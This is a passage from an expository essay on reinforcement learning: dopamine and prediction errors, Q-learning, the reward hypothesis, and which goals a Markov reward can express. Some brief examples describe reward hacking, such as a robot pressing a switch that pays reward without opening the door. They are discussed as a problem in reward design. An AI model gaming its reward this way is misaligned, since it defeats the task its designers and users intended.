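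The results are also a reason not to equate these bursts with pleasure. A monkey presumably still enjoys juice that it expects, but its dopamine neurons hardly respond. In other experiments, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still responded to sweet tastes with the usual facial movements.

In 2019 Barto wrote that it was almost universally accepted that dopamine bursts convey reward prediction errors. He was more careful about whether these were temporal-difference errors, saying only that evidence supported the idea. He also considered it possible that the brain uses something like the actor and critic, with dopamine training both. In one version he described, they occupy different parts of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. This anatomical hypothesis could be wrong even if dopamine does convey prediction errors.

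### Looking forward or looking back

Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the prediction-error account of dopamine in 2022. They proposed that animals work backward from a reward to find what came before it, whereas a temporal-difference learner works forward from a signal to the rewards that follow. In their account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

Suppose a light comes on shortly before 90% of an animal's rewards, but the chance that it has just been on at a randomly chosen moment is only 10%. The difference of 80 percentage points suggests that the light is related to the reward. An animal that meets thousands of sights and sounds for every meal could save a lot of effort by looking for causes only when it finds food.

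Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice and compared it with the predictions of both theories. In one test, thirsty mice received drops of sugar water at random times. A learner that predicts rewards should come to expect some sugar water in that place, so its error at each drop should stay about the same or shrink. The mice's dopamine response instead grew as they received more drops. The researchers also did not find the signal moving steadily backward from reward to cue, as the error does in the corridor table.

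Supporters of the prediction-error account have replied with experiments. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the dopamine signal in mice moved gradually from the reward to an earlier odour. This contradicts one of the main objections, although the shift may be visible only under some training conditions.

In 2025 Lu Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues published a more direct comparison. Mice learned that an odour predicted water, and then the experimenters began giving them extra water between trials. The dopamine response to the odour became weaker. But if a second odour signalled the extra water, the response to the first odour stayed much stronger. On the backward-looking theory, the extra water should weaken the link in both cases, because the first odour now comes before a smaller share of all rewards. A temporal-difference model predicted the difference between the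 two cases if it treated the time between trials as a situation with its own value.

This proviso is a weakness as well as a strength. A temporal-difference model needs a description of the animal's situations, and nobody can directly observe which description the brain uses. If researchers can choose a new description for each experiment, the theory becomes hard to refute. Fixing the description in advance and using it to predict the results of several experiments would be a stronger test.

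The spacing of rewards raises another difficulty. In work first released in 2023, Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues found that when they spaced trials ten times further apart, mice learned in about a tenth as many trials. The corridor learner moves its predictions halfway towards their targets in each run, however long the robot waits between runs. A temporal-difference model could use a learning rate that depends on the spacing, but that rate would need an explanation from outside the basic theory. Either view would still have to explain blocking and the effects of unexpected reward.

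Some researchers doubt that the error trains a critic. Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman reported in 2023 that the early learning of mice fitted a model that adjusts the policy directly, with dopamine controlling how much the animal learns from each experience. At least for this type of learning, the brain would then have an actor but not the kind of critic that Barto and colleagues gave their pole balancer.

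It is well established that many dopamine neurons respond more strongly to a surprising reward than to an expected one, and that many come to respond to a signal that predicts reward. Experiments that activate these neurons also give good evidence that bursts of firing can cause learning. Researchers disagree about whether the calculation that produces the bursts is the temporal-difference error, a backward search for causes, or a mixture that varies with the task, and experiments so far have not settled the question.

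Later findings also cast doubt on Montague and colleagues' idea that dopamine carries one number to the whole brain. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reanalysed recordings from mice and found that some dopamine neurons responded as if the predicted reward were large and others as if it were small. Together the neurons could represent a range of possible rewards rather than a single average. Dopamine neurons that connect to the rear of the striatum differ even more, because they respond to threatening events and help mice learn to avoid them.

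## The reward hypothesis: all goals as a sum of rewards

The pole balancer of 1983 had a reward and a way to predict it. A general statement of the problem it was solving came from optimal control, a branch of engineering that developed separately. Engineers in that field used the number to be maximized to measure how good a plan was, and they calculated the best plan in advance. They had never used the number to train a system.

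### Bellman's sum

In the 1950s Richard Bellman studied decisions that come in stages, where each choice affects what is possible later. In 1957 he introduced the Markov decision process, the form of problem that the corridor robot faces. His central equation gives the value of a state under the best policy:

v(s) = the maximum, over all actions, of the expected value of r + γv(s′)

In cell B of the corridor, moving forward is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and moving back is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so B's value is 9. The equation reduces a long chain of decisions to a one-step comparison in each state. But this can be impractical when there are many states. Four measurements with ten levels each give 10,000 states, and eight give 100 million. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

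In Thorndike's law of effect, satisfaction strengthens a response, and the law can hold even if the animal isn't maximizing anything. Bellman's reward is instead a term in a sum that determines which policy is best, whether or not anyone ever learns that policy.

These two traditions stayed mostly apart until the 1980s, probably in part because dynamic programming needs known probabilities and usually works backward from the end. Among the exceptions, John Andreae discussed learning machines in terms of Markov decision processes in 1969, and Ian Witten published a temporal-difference rule in 1977. In 1989 Chris Watkins combined the two traditions in his doctoral thesis, in a form that most of the field adopted.

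His method, Q-learning, stores a number for each action in each state. The number estimates the return from taking that action now and acting in the best way afterwards. After every step the learner updates it:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

α sets the speed of learning. The bracket is a temporal-difference error that uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever the learner does there. A learner that predicts the coin-tossing robot's actual returns will arrive at about 4.3, 5.2 and 7.4 for the three cells. With Q-learning, the same robot arrives at 8.1, 9 and 10 for "forward" and 7.29, 7.29 and 8.1 for "back", so it learns the best policy even though it still chooses its actions by coin toss.

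In Q-learning, the reward trains the system and also defines the best behaviour. Sutton and Barto organized their textbook, first published in 1998, around that definition. They count any effective way of solving the problem as reinforcement learning, including Bellman's calculations. This made it possible to say what a system is for without saying how it learns, which a general account of purpose needs to do.

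### Reward the end and not the means

Sutton and Barto place the source of the reward outside the agent because the reward defines the agent's task. An agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to do the task, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the result they want and leave the method to the agent. A chess program should get a reward for winning but not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find ways to capture pieces and still lose the game. Hints about method belong in the agent's starting policy or its first estimates of value, where experience can correct them. Samuel's checkers program, by contrast, always counted extra pieces as good.

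A drawback of this advice is that a reward given only for reaching the end may rarely come. It can also be hard to say what the end is. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a walking robot earns reward at every step for moving forward. Moving forward is the end if the robot only has to walk, but a means if it has to fetch something.

### The hypothesis, phrase by phrase

In 2004, Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. The textbook's second edition credits the computer scientist Michael Littman with suggesting the hypothesis. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Littman co-wrote with Abel, Precup and others, attributes it to both him and Sutton. It is not clear who contributed the idea and who the wording.

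The hypothesis covers all goals, so a single goal that no reward can express would refute it, and whether one exists depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as an order of preference among histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does over some period. They leave the environment out of the definition, so a person can have the goal of living to 200 even if the world doesn't allow it. They are wary of defining a goal by the behaviour that achieves it, because an intelligent agent would then have little to do except carry out that behaviour.

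"Well thought of" means that we can describe goals by rewards, whether or not the agent contains a reward signal. If any description will do, the claim is empty, because even a stone in a field maximizes its return if we assign it a reward of 1 for every second it stays put. Bowling and colleagues set a stricter test, in which some reward must rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. The test doesn't require the reward to be simple enough to write down, although an engineer would presumably expect that of a good way to think about a goal.

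"Expected" means averaged over chance, so a certain reward of 10 counts for less than an even chance of 0 or 21. Someone who maximises expected reward can still prefer a certain £10 to an even chance of £21 or nothing, because £10 may give them a reward of 10 and £21 a reward of only 15, which makes the gamble's expected reward 7.5.

"Cumulative" means that the rewards of different moments add up. Suppose a traveller with three days wants to see Rome, Paris and Vienna. If a day in Paris earns 5 and a day in either of the others earns 4, three days in Paris earn 15 and the tour earns only 13. The designer can fix this by rewarding each city only once, but then the reward depends on where the traveller has already been, so a record of past visits has to be kept. That record is short for three cities, but a reward for telling a good story might depend on every sentence so far.

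The word "received" causes a problem because the sum counts whatever reward arrives, whether or not the goal has been achieved. This is true of both kinds of signal that Bowling and colleagues allow, one that the agent can work out from its own observations and one that an outside observer supplies. If the corridor robot found a switch that delivered 10 without opening the door, pressing it would be as good as leaving. Many human goals seem to require more than receiving a signal. A mother who wants her daughter to be safe abroad does not achieve this by receiving forged letters that say so. One could make the reward depend on the daughter's actual safety, but the mother has no sure way to receive such a signal.

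"Scalar" means that the reward is a single number. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot gets a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Suppose a search on a low battery finds a can four times in five and otherwise ends in a rescue. Leaving later steps aside, the average reward for searching is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, which is better than the 0 for standing still. If the reward for a rescue were −5, the average would be −0.2. Somebody therefore has to decide how many cans make up for one rescue, which the preference order of 1981 had left open.

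### Advice, theory or definition?

Engineers can treat the hypothesis as advice to look for a reward that a machine would maximize by doing what they want. The advice can be good even if some goals can't be expressed as a sum of rewards. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the hypothesis was originally meant for a similar purpose, to organize people's thinking about goals. The advice would be bad wherever a designer could state the goal more easily in another form, such as a list of limits that the machine must respect.

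A theory of how animals and people work would also have to claim that brains contain something like a reward signal and that learning tends to increase its sum. The dopamine experiments give this some support. But *we need a field of reward function design* points out that part of the dispute is about words. Brains don't do reinforcement learning if the term means the algorithms in current computer science papers, but they probably do if it means anything that resembles Thorndike's law of effect. The broader claim is much easier to accept, but it doesn't imply that an animal maximizes a sum.

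*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes a 1971 experiment in which rats learned to run along an alley for food. Hungry rats ran faster than well-fed ones. A third group learned while hungry but was tested when well fed. These rats ran more slowly at once, before they could discover that the food was now less satisfying. If training had only stored how rewarding the run was, they should have started at their old speed. Adding hunger to the description of the rat's state is not enough to explain the result, because these rats had never run the alley well fed and so had no learned value for doing so. A theory of animal behavior needs some further way for hunger to change the value of food immediately.

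Readers can also treat the hypothesis as a definition, under which having a goal means maximizing an expected sum of rewards. No experiment could refute a definition, but the definition could be a poor one if it excluded things we ordinarily call goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* compares the hypothesis to the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation. When David Abel presented the paper to a journal club in March 2026, he said that everybody uses the word "agency" but nobody has defined it precisely, as was the case with "computation" before Turing.

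The comparison with Turing's definition of computability sets a high standard. People accepted that definition partly because other mathematicians reached equivalent ones from quite different ideas. But definitions of a goal as a reward, a set point or an order of preference are equivalent only under special conditions. Keramati and Gutkin's theory describes one such case, in which an animal maximizes reward by staying near its set point.

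These readings are easy to confuse. TD-Gammon's success is evidence that rewarding wins is a good way to build a backgammon program, but not that human players maximize a sum of rewards, or that wanting to win means maximizing one.

### Is reward enough for intelligence?

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough*. Researchers had often given each ability an objective of its own, such as recognizing objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and his colleagues proposed that maximizing reward could produce most or all of these abilities. Their argument goes roughly like this:

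1. A reward can represent an agent's goal.
2. In a rich environment, earning a lot of even a simple reward takes many abilities.
3. We can therefore understand those abilities as means to reward.
4. An agent can acquire them by trial and error, because they bring it more reward.
5. A powerful enough reinforcement learner could therefore be generally intelligent.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it would have to recognize and pick up pebbles, find beaches, understand the tides and perhaps persuade people to help. The paper also discusses the game of Go, where researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately. DeepMind's AlphaZero received a reward only for the result of each game and learned to handle all of them.

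A simple reward can plausibly call for many abilities, but it is harder to say whether an agent would learn them. A reward can be enough to specify a task without being enough for an agent to learn it. In the ten-cell corridor, a reward at the door defines the task completely, yet a random searcher needed about a thousand runs to earn it once. Silver and his colleagues gave no guarantee about how long learning would take. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself under exact rules, but an agent collecting pebbles has no comparable simulator for tides and people.

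Language is another difficult case, because language models learn it mostly by predicting the next word. McGill University course slides on the paper list next-word prediction among the specialized objectives that reward was meant to replace. A defender could call each correct prediction a reward, but any objective can be redefined this way, which removes the contrast between reward and specialized objectives.

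Part of the conclusion may also be true by definition. In a 2021 discussion that AIhub published, Sutton, like McCarthy, defined intelligence by the ability to achieve goals. If goals are rewards, an agent that is very good at maximizing reward in many environments is intelligent by that definition. Whether trial and error can produce such an agent remains an open question that can't be answered by definition.

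Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that the idea goes back to *Homo economicus*, the economists' imaginary person who always maximizes personal gain, and that it overlaps with radical behaviourism. A doubtful origin doesn't make the idea wrong, but the history is a useful warning, because economists have long described choices as maximizing a single quantity without showing that people compute one.

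### When goals conflict

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver's group in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accepted that intelligence may consist in maximizing reward but denied that a single number is enough. They argued that animals have to balance several needs and seem to have more than one kind of reward signal. They wanted artificial agents to receive a separate reward for each objective.

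Suppose a household robot has one score for cleanliness and another for quiet. Plan A scores 10 and 0, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 4 and 4. The owner wants a fair amount of both, so prefers C. If the designer combines the scores by a weighted average, no weights make C the best plan. C always gets 4, while A and B each get 5 with equal weights, and one of them gets more than 5 with any other weights.

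A single number can still represent the owner's preference. The designer could rate each plan by the lower of its two scores, which gives C a 4 and the others 0. But calculating that number requires keeping both scores until the end. So the example shows only that adding up a fixed mixture of the two at each step can lose information.

Vamplew and colleagues made the more practical argument that separate rewards help when priorities change, even if a single number would be enough. If the owner starts working nights and wants more quiet, a robot that has learned separate predictions for noise and dirt can reweight them at once, while one that has learned only the combined number has to relearn it. Vamplew and colleagues also thought it risky to give a very capable agent a single fixed reward, because the agent would give no weight to anything its designers left out. Separate rewards would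 make it easier to see and correct how the agent trades one aim against another, but they would not help with an aim nobody thought to include.

*Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay with almost the same title as Glukhov's, shows how a single reward can also mislead a learner. Suppose a young bird gets more reward the better its song sounds. This is a sensible way to teach it the notes, but the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food. The same reward would encourage it to practise least when it sings worst, which is when it most needs practice. One solution is to train the part of the brain that shapes the song with one signal and the part that plans the day with another. Each part could still maximize a single number, as Klopf had imagined for his neurons, but the whole bird would not.

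### Where rewards come from

The mathematics of reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Barto considers this an advantage because the same theory can then apply to many different machines and animals. But it leaves a gap in any explanation of purpose. Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, such as working for a prize, from intrinsic motivation, such as exploring out of curiosity. Because the agent's reward comes from its environment, many people assumed that reinforcement learning could deal only with extrinsic motivation.

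Barto replies that they drew the agent's boundary in the wrong place. The agent in the theory is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and the critic is another part of the same nervous system. A piece of food is outside the animal, but the signal it sets off is inside, and other events in the brain can set off a similar signal.

A designer can therefore build curiosity into the reward. In one of Sutton's methods, an action that the agent has not tried for n steps earns a bonus of κ√n. If κ is 0.1, an action untried for 100 steps earns a bonus of 1, which may be enough to make it worth another try. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built artificial curiosity in 1991, stressed that curiosity needed no separate learning mechanism, since the agent learns from the bonus as it does from any other reward.

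In animals, evolution presumably shaped the critic. Evolution favours fitness, which means leaving descendants, but an animal cannot learn from a signal that arrives after its death. Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto studied how reward relates to fitness in a 2009 paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They gave simulated creatures a reward function, let them learn from it for a lifetime, and measured their fitness by a separate standard, such as how much they had eaten. They repeated this with many reward functions to find the one that led to the greatest average fitness.

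The best reward function often differed from fitness itself. In one experiment, creatures could get food by opening boxes, but the boxes held no food during the first half of the creatures' lives. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, so the creatures practised while there was nothing to eat and were ready when the food came.

Suppose a creature needs 20 attempts to learn to open a box and has time for 30 attempts once the food appears. If only food is rewarding, it has no reason to touch the boxes earlier, so it spends 20 attempts learning and eats 10 times. A creature that enjoys opening boxes has already learned how by the time the food appears, so it eats 30 times. Rewarding box-opening helps because the creature's life is short and it learns slowly. A creature that knew about the food in advance and could plan perfectly would do just as well with food as its only reward.

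This seems to contradict the advice to reward the end and not the means, since opening an empty box is only a means. But Singh and colleagues tested each reward against fitness and discarded those that did badly, whereas a designer who adds a reward for activity, as in the corridor robot that never left, is guessing. Evolution also tests its rewards, but only in the environments where an animal's ancestors lived. The taste for sugar that may have guided our ancestors to ripe fruit now guides us to sweets.

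In 2010, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Jonathan Sorg concluded that there is no sharp line between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Eating contributes to fitness fairly directly and playing with a box less directly, but the animal learns from both in the same way. In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton discussed where machines' rewards could come from. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes the essay as saying that the world offers plenty of signals to use.

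The box experiment also makes it harder to treat the reward hypothesis as a definition of purpose. The creature learns to increase its reward, but it has that reward because of the reward's effect on fitness. If its goal is to maximize its reward, it wants to open boxes as well as eat, but if its goal is whatever the reward was selected for, it opens boxes in order to eat. The first answer fits the hypothesis better, because the creature receives its reward but never its fitness.

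## Which goals a reward can and cannot express

If a goal is an order of preference among histories, as Bowling and colleagues propose, the reward hypothesis becomes the mathematical claim that a sum of rewards can reproduce every such order. This is false in general but true for goals that meet certain conditions. Most of these conditions are older than reinforcement learning. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which a person's choices among gambles amount to maximizing the average of a single number, called utility.

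### From preferences to numbers

Suppose someone ranks an apple, a banana and a bar of chocolate, and also ranks gambles that have these as prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires four things:

1. Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or likes both equally.
2. Transitivity: if the person prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, they also prefer the apple to the chocolate.
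3. Independence: if the person prefers the apple to the banana, they also prefer a coin toss for the apple or the chocolate to the same toss for the banana or the chocolate.
4. Continuity: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana.

Continuity lets us assign a number to each outcome. If the banana is as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, we can give the chocolate a utility of 0, the apple 1 and the banana 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the unit of a temperature scale, but it determines the utilities of all other outcomes. The theorem is that a utility of this kind exists if and only if the preferences meet all four conditions.

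An order that also ranks gambles therefore shows how much better one outcome is than another, unlike Barto and Sutton's order of 1981.

Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem to histories. If a goal meets the four conditions, every history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be how much that step changes the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to work it out.

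### A condition about time

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. A goal must meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, before a Markov reward can express it. If we put the same step in front of two histories, the difference in value between them must shrink by a factor γ, or stay the same if γ is 1. The factor may depend on the step, but not on the histories that follow it.

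A preference ordering doesn't show how much better one history is than another, so the formal version of the condition uses gambles. If γ is 1, the agent must not mind which of the two histories, G or H, the extra step delays. It must be indifferent between a fair coin toss that yields either "the step, then G" or H and one that yields either "the step, then H" or G. If γ is below 1, both coins must be weighted so that the delayed history comes up with probability 1/(1 + γ).

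For example, suppose the step is the corridor robot's move from A to B, with a reward of 0 and a γ of 0.9, and that G is worth 10 and H is worth 0. The delayed history comes up with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.526. The average value is 0.9 × 10/1.9, or about 4.74, whether G or H is delayed, so the condition holds.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step t such that the utility u of any history h satisfies

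u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This equation also linked neighbouring cells in the corridor. It follows from the indifference between the two gambles when H is the empty history, which has a utility of 0. Here r(t) is the utility of a history that consists of step t alone.

The theorem extends from histories to policies with one more assumption, that one policy is better than another if, from some point on, the histories it has produced so far are always preferable to the other's. This allows for both goals with a deadline and goals that continue indefinitely.

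The reward is unique apart from its scale. Doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a constant to every step can change it, as it did for the corridor robot that never left.

The theorem also makes the discount γ part of the goal, since it follows from the preferences, although designers often treat it as a setting they can adjust to make learning easier. Suppose a day at the beach is worth 10 and two in a row are worth 18. Since 18 = 10 + γ × 10, γ must be 0.8. Bowling and colleagues use this calculation in an algorithm that recovers the whole reward and discount from preferences among histories of at most two steps.

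Their work builds on two earlier papers. Silviu Pitis, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), added three conditions to the original four and argued that one fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational. In a game that ends, for example, γ has to drop to 0 at the end so that nothing afterwards counts. Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh needed only one extra condition in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). Under this condition, which they called memorylessness, a past shared by two histories does not affect which of them is better. Each step then has a reward and a multiplier, but the multiplier can be greater than 1, so that later rewards count for more. Bowling and colleagues show that their condition is the same except that it excludes multipliers greater than 1.

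### Two turns in the same direction

Abel and colleagues had asked a narrower question in 2021. They took a Markov decision process without its rewards and asked whether a designer could always add a Markov reward that expresses a given task. They considered three kinds of task:

1. A set of acceptable policies, which must all be equally good and better than every other policy.
2. An order of preference among policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
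3. An order of preference among sequences of steps of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs unranked.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" shows that, for each kind of task it considers, there are some that no Markov reward can express. One example is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

A two-cell example shows the difficulty. Suppose a robot turns left or right in cell 1, arrives in cell 2 either way, and turns left or right again. The acceptable policies are left-left and right-right. Left-left beats left-right only if turning left in cell 2 earns more than turning right, but right-right beats right-left only if turning right in cell 2 earns more than turning left. No reward for a turn in cell 2 can meet both conditions.

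This task breaks the condition about time because the better turn in cell 2 depends on the earlier turn. The designer can fix this by enlarging the state so that "cell 2 after a left turn" and "cell 2 after a right turn" count as different states. A reward of 1 for a matching turn then expresses the task.

A reward also cannot express a preference between two policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches, because both produce the same histories and earn the same return. Bowling and colleagues define goals by outcomes, which excludes such preferences. That seems reasonable for most machines, though people value a friend's readiness to help in an emergency even if no emergency happens.

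Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a reward whenever one exists. For each policy, it calculates how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding unknown reward. Each requirement that one policy beat another then becomes a linear inequality, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none. For a set of acceptable policies, the method only has to compare them with unacceptable ones that differ from one of them in a single state, as left-right differs from left-left.

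The method is efficient if the rewards can be any numbers. If the designer can use only a fixed list of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

A task that a reward can express in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both. Suppose a robot should press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In one building, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room, so a robot doing the task ends up in room 1. In another building the buttons have the opposite effects, so the robot ends up in room 2. If the reward depends only on the room, room 1 must have a higher reward than room 2 in the first building and a lower one in the second.

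To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used their method to test whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in a set became less alike. The share was higher when acceptable policies could differ in value, provided that each still had a higher value than every unacceptable one.

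So inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially constructed examples. The experiment provides weaker evidence about the tasks people care about, because two policies drawn at random rarely serve any recognisable purpose.

In a second experiment, a learner used a reward the method had designed. The learner moved through a grid four cells wide and three high, with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, and slipped sideways 35% of the time. Only two policies, both extremely cautious, were acceptable. Over 50 repetitions of 250 short episodes, Q-learning with the designed reward quickly found one of them. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had an advantage, though, because its designers had to know the acceptable policies to construct it, and in effect they converted that knowledge into rewards.

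### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three classes of task that engineers might well want. They required the reward to rank all policies correctly. They argued that identifying only the best policy would not be enough, because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds it, and the reward must also distinguish better from worse among the policies the learner does find.

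The first class combines several rewards by some rule. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A single Markov reward therefore cannot, in general, rank policies by their worst score or by how many of their scores reach a target. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining several people's preferences.

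The second class involves risk. A reward that rises more slowly than the money, as in the earlier £10 example, can express caution about a single gamble but not about a series of them. Suppose someone values their total winnings at the square root of the amount in pounds. Winning £100 raises the value from 0 to 10, but winning a second £100 raises it only to about 14.1. The reward for winning £100 would have to be 10 the first time and about 4.1 the second, so it cannot depend only on the latest step. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard formulas for risk aversion can turn the return from one Markov reward into the return from another, at least if γ is 0.5 or more. A designer can fix the example by including the person's winnings in the state.

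Some attitudes to risk are harder to repair because they break independence. In choices of a kind the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain £1 million to prefer the 11% chance of £1 million too.

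*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites Allais in arguing that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. Independence does rule out the pattern Allais described, but the person with the square-root values is cautious and still satisfies independence. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's behaviour from their goals. Someone might make Allais's choices by mistake and change them after seeing the inconsistency, but the choices are harder to call a mistake if the person stands by them after reflection.

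Skalse and Abate's third class, which they call modal tasks, depends on what the agent could have done. An example is the instruction "always be able to return to the start". Suppose a door in the corridor lets the robot go from B to C but not back. The robot should stay out of C, even if it never goes back to A. A designer who knows about the door can penalize entering C, but the same penalty would be pointless in a corridor where the door opens both ways.

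More generally, for any one known environment, some ordinary reward expresses a given modal task. No single ordinary reward expresses it in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation, because reinforcement learning is meant for environments the designer does not fully know. The agent might still learn how the doors work and calculate the penalty itself. That would give it a workable goal, but the reward would then depend on the agent's model of the world, and an error in the model could make a dangerous move look safe.

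### Values with no common scale

A student can become a musician or a lawyer and prefers neither career, even if the lawyer's salary rises by £500 a year. So having no preference need not mean that the two careers are equally good, since the extra money would then make law the better choice. No pair of utilities fits this case, because equal utilities would imply a preference for law after the raise, and unequal ones would imply a preference before it.

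The student's values violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about happiness and justice, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length.

One could reply that the student has not thought hard enough, or that a machine has to choose something, so its designer may as well set a trade-off rate. Abel and colleagues' definition allows the designer to do this, because a reward expresses an incomplete order if it agrees with the preferences the order contains. But the reward also ranks the pairs the order leaves unranked, and somebody who later inspects it cannot tell which rankings came from the student's goal and which the designer invented.

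### A duty that no benefit outweighs

Suppose the owner of a delivery robot cares most about avoiding injuries and wants it to maximize deliveries only when choosing between equally safe plans. The designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered and −1 million for an injury. A shortcut allows two more deliveries but adds a one-in-a-million chance of injury. The average gain is 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot takes the shortcut. A larger penalty would prevent this, but however large the penalty, the robot would still accept an added risk of injury if the risk were small enough or the shortcut allowed enough extra deliveries.

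The owner's goal violates continuity. The owner prefers a safe delivery to staying in the depot, and prefers staying there to an injury. Continuity therefore requires some gamble between a safe delivery and an injury to be exactly as good as staying in the depot. But the owner would reject every such gamble, however small the chance of injury.

In practice a large penalty may be enough. If the robot can deliver at most 1,000 parcels, and any two plans that differ in safety differ by at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of injury, any penalty above 10 million makes the safer plan score higher. Skalse and Abate's result still applies because they also rank policies that choose randomly between plans, and the risks of those policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

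A defender can also deny that anyone really has such a goal. Every trip carries some risk, so a robot that strictly put safety first would never leave the depot. This strong reply suggests that the owner wants something else, such as a limit on the risk.

But a limit on risk can violate independence. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of injury. The fast route delivers 10 parcels at twice the limit, and the slow route delivers 5 at exactly the limit, so the slow route is better. Now suppose the robot goes out only if a fair coin lands heads. The fast route then delivers 5 parcels on average and its overall risk falls to the limit, while the slow route delivers only 2.5, so the fast route is now better.

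Once the coin toss has sent the robot out, the robot takes a route that would have been forbidden without the toss. Bowling and colleagues point out that such limits make the right action depend on events that could have happened but did not, which they find harder to accept than a failure of independence alone. The owner could avoid the problem by applying the limit to each trip separately, but could then no longer balance a risky trip against safer ones.

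Another option is to replace the single number with a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. Melvin Hausner did this for utility in 1953 by dropping the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework of this kind for Markov decision processes. The framework can express the owner's original duty exactly, including its unwelcome implication that a tiny difference in safety outweighs any number of parcels.

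### Fairness between two children

A parent has one toy for two children, Ann and Ben, and does not mind which of them gets it. The parent would still rather toss a coin than give it to Ann outright. If giving the toy to either child has a utility of 1, the coin toss also has an expected utility of 1, so it cannot rank above giving the toy to Ann or to Ben.

This breaks independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to be as good as each of them. Rating each plan by the lower of two scores, as in the household robot example, expresses the preference, because giving the toy to Ann scores 1 for her and 0 for Ben, while the coin toss scores 0.5 for each. But Skalse and Abate proved that no single Markov reward reproduces a ranking by the lowest score, except where one of the scores is never higher than any other.

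The usual defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the toy after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the toy because her parent picked her", so the designer can add a reward for holding the draw. This seems right if the parent cares about how the decision was made. The state must then record the procedure, and there must be some way to recognise a fair draw.

The same defence could rescue almost any preference. If someone prefers the apple to the banana on its own but reverses the preference in a coin toss, we could say that a banana won in a coin toss is different from an ordinary banana. If we always allow such redescriptions, no preference can violate the conditions, so the conditions can't distinguish rational goals from irrational ones. A redescription therefore needs independent support, such as evidence that people object to favouritism even when it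 does not change who gets the toy.

### A promise that depends on the past

Suppose a robot should help a neighbour on Saturday if it promised to on Monday, and recharge if it didn't. If the state on Saturday doesn't record whether the robot promised, a Markov reward for Saturday's action would have to rank helping both above and below recharging.

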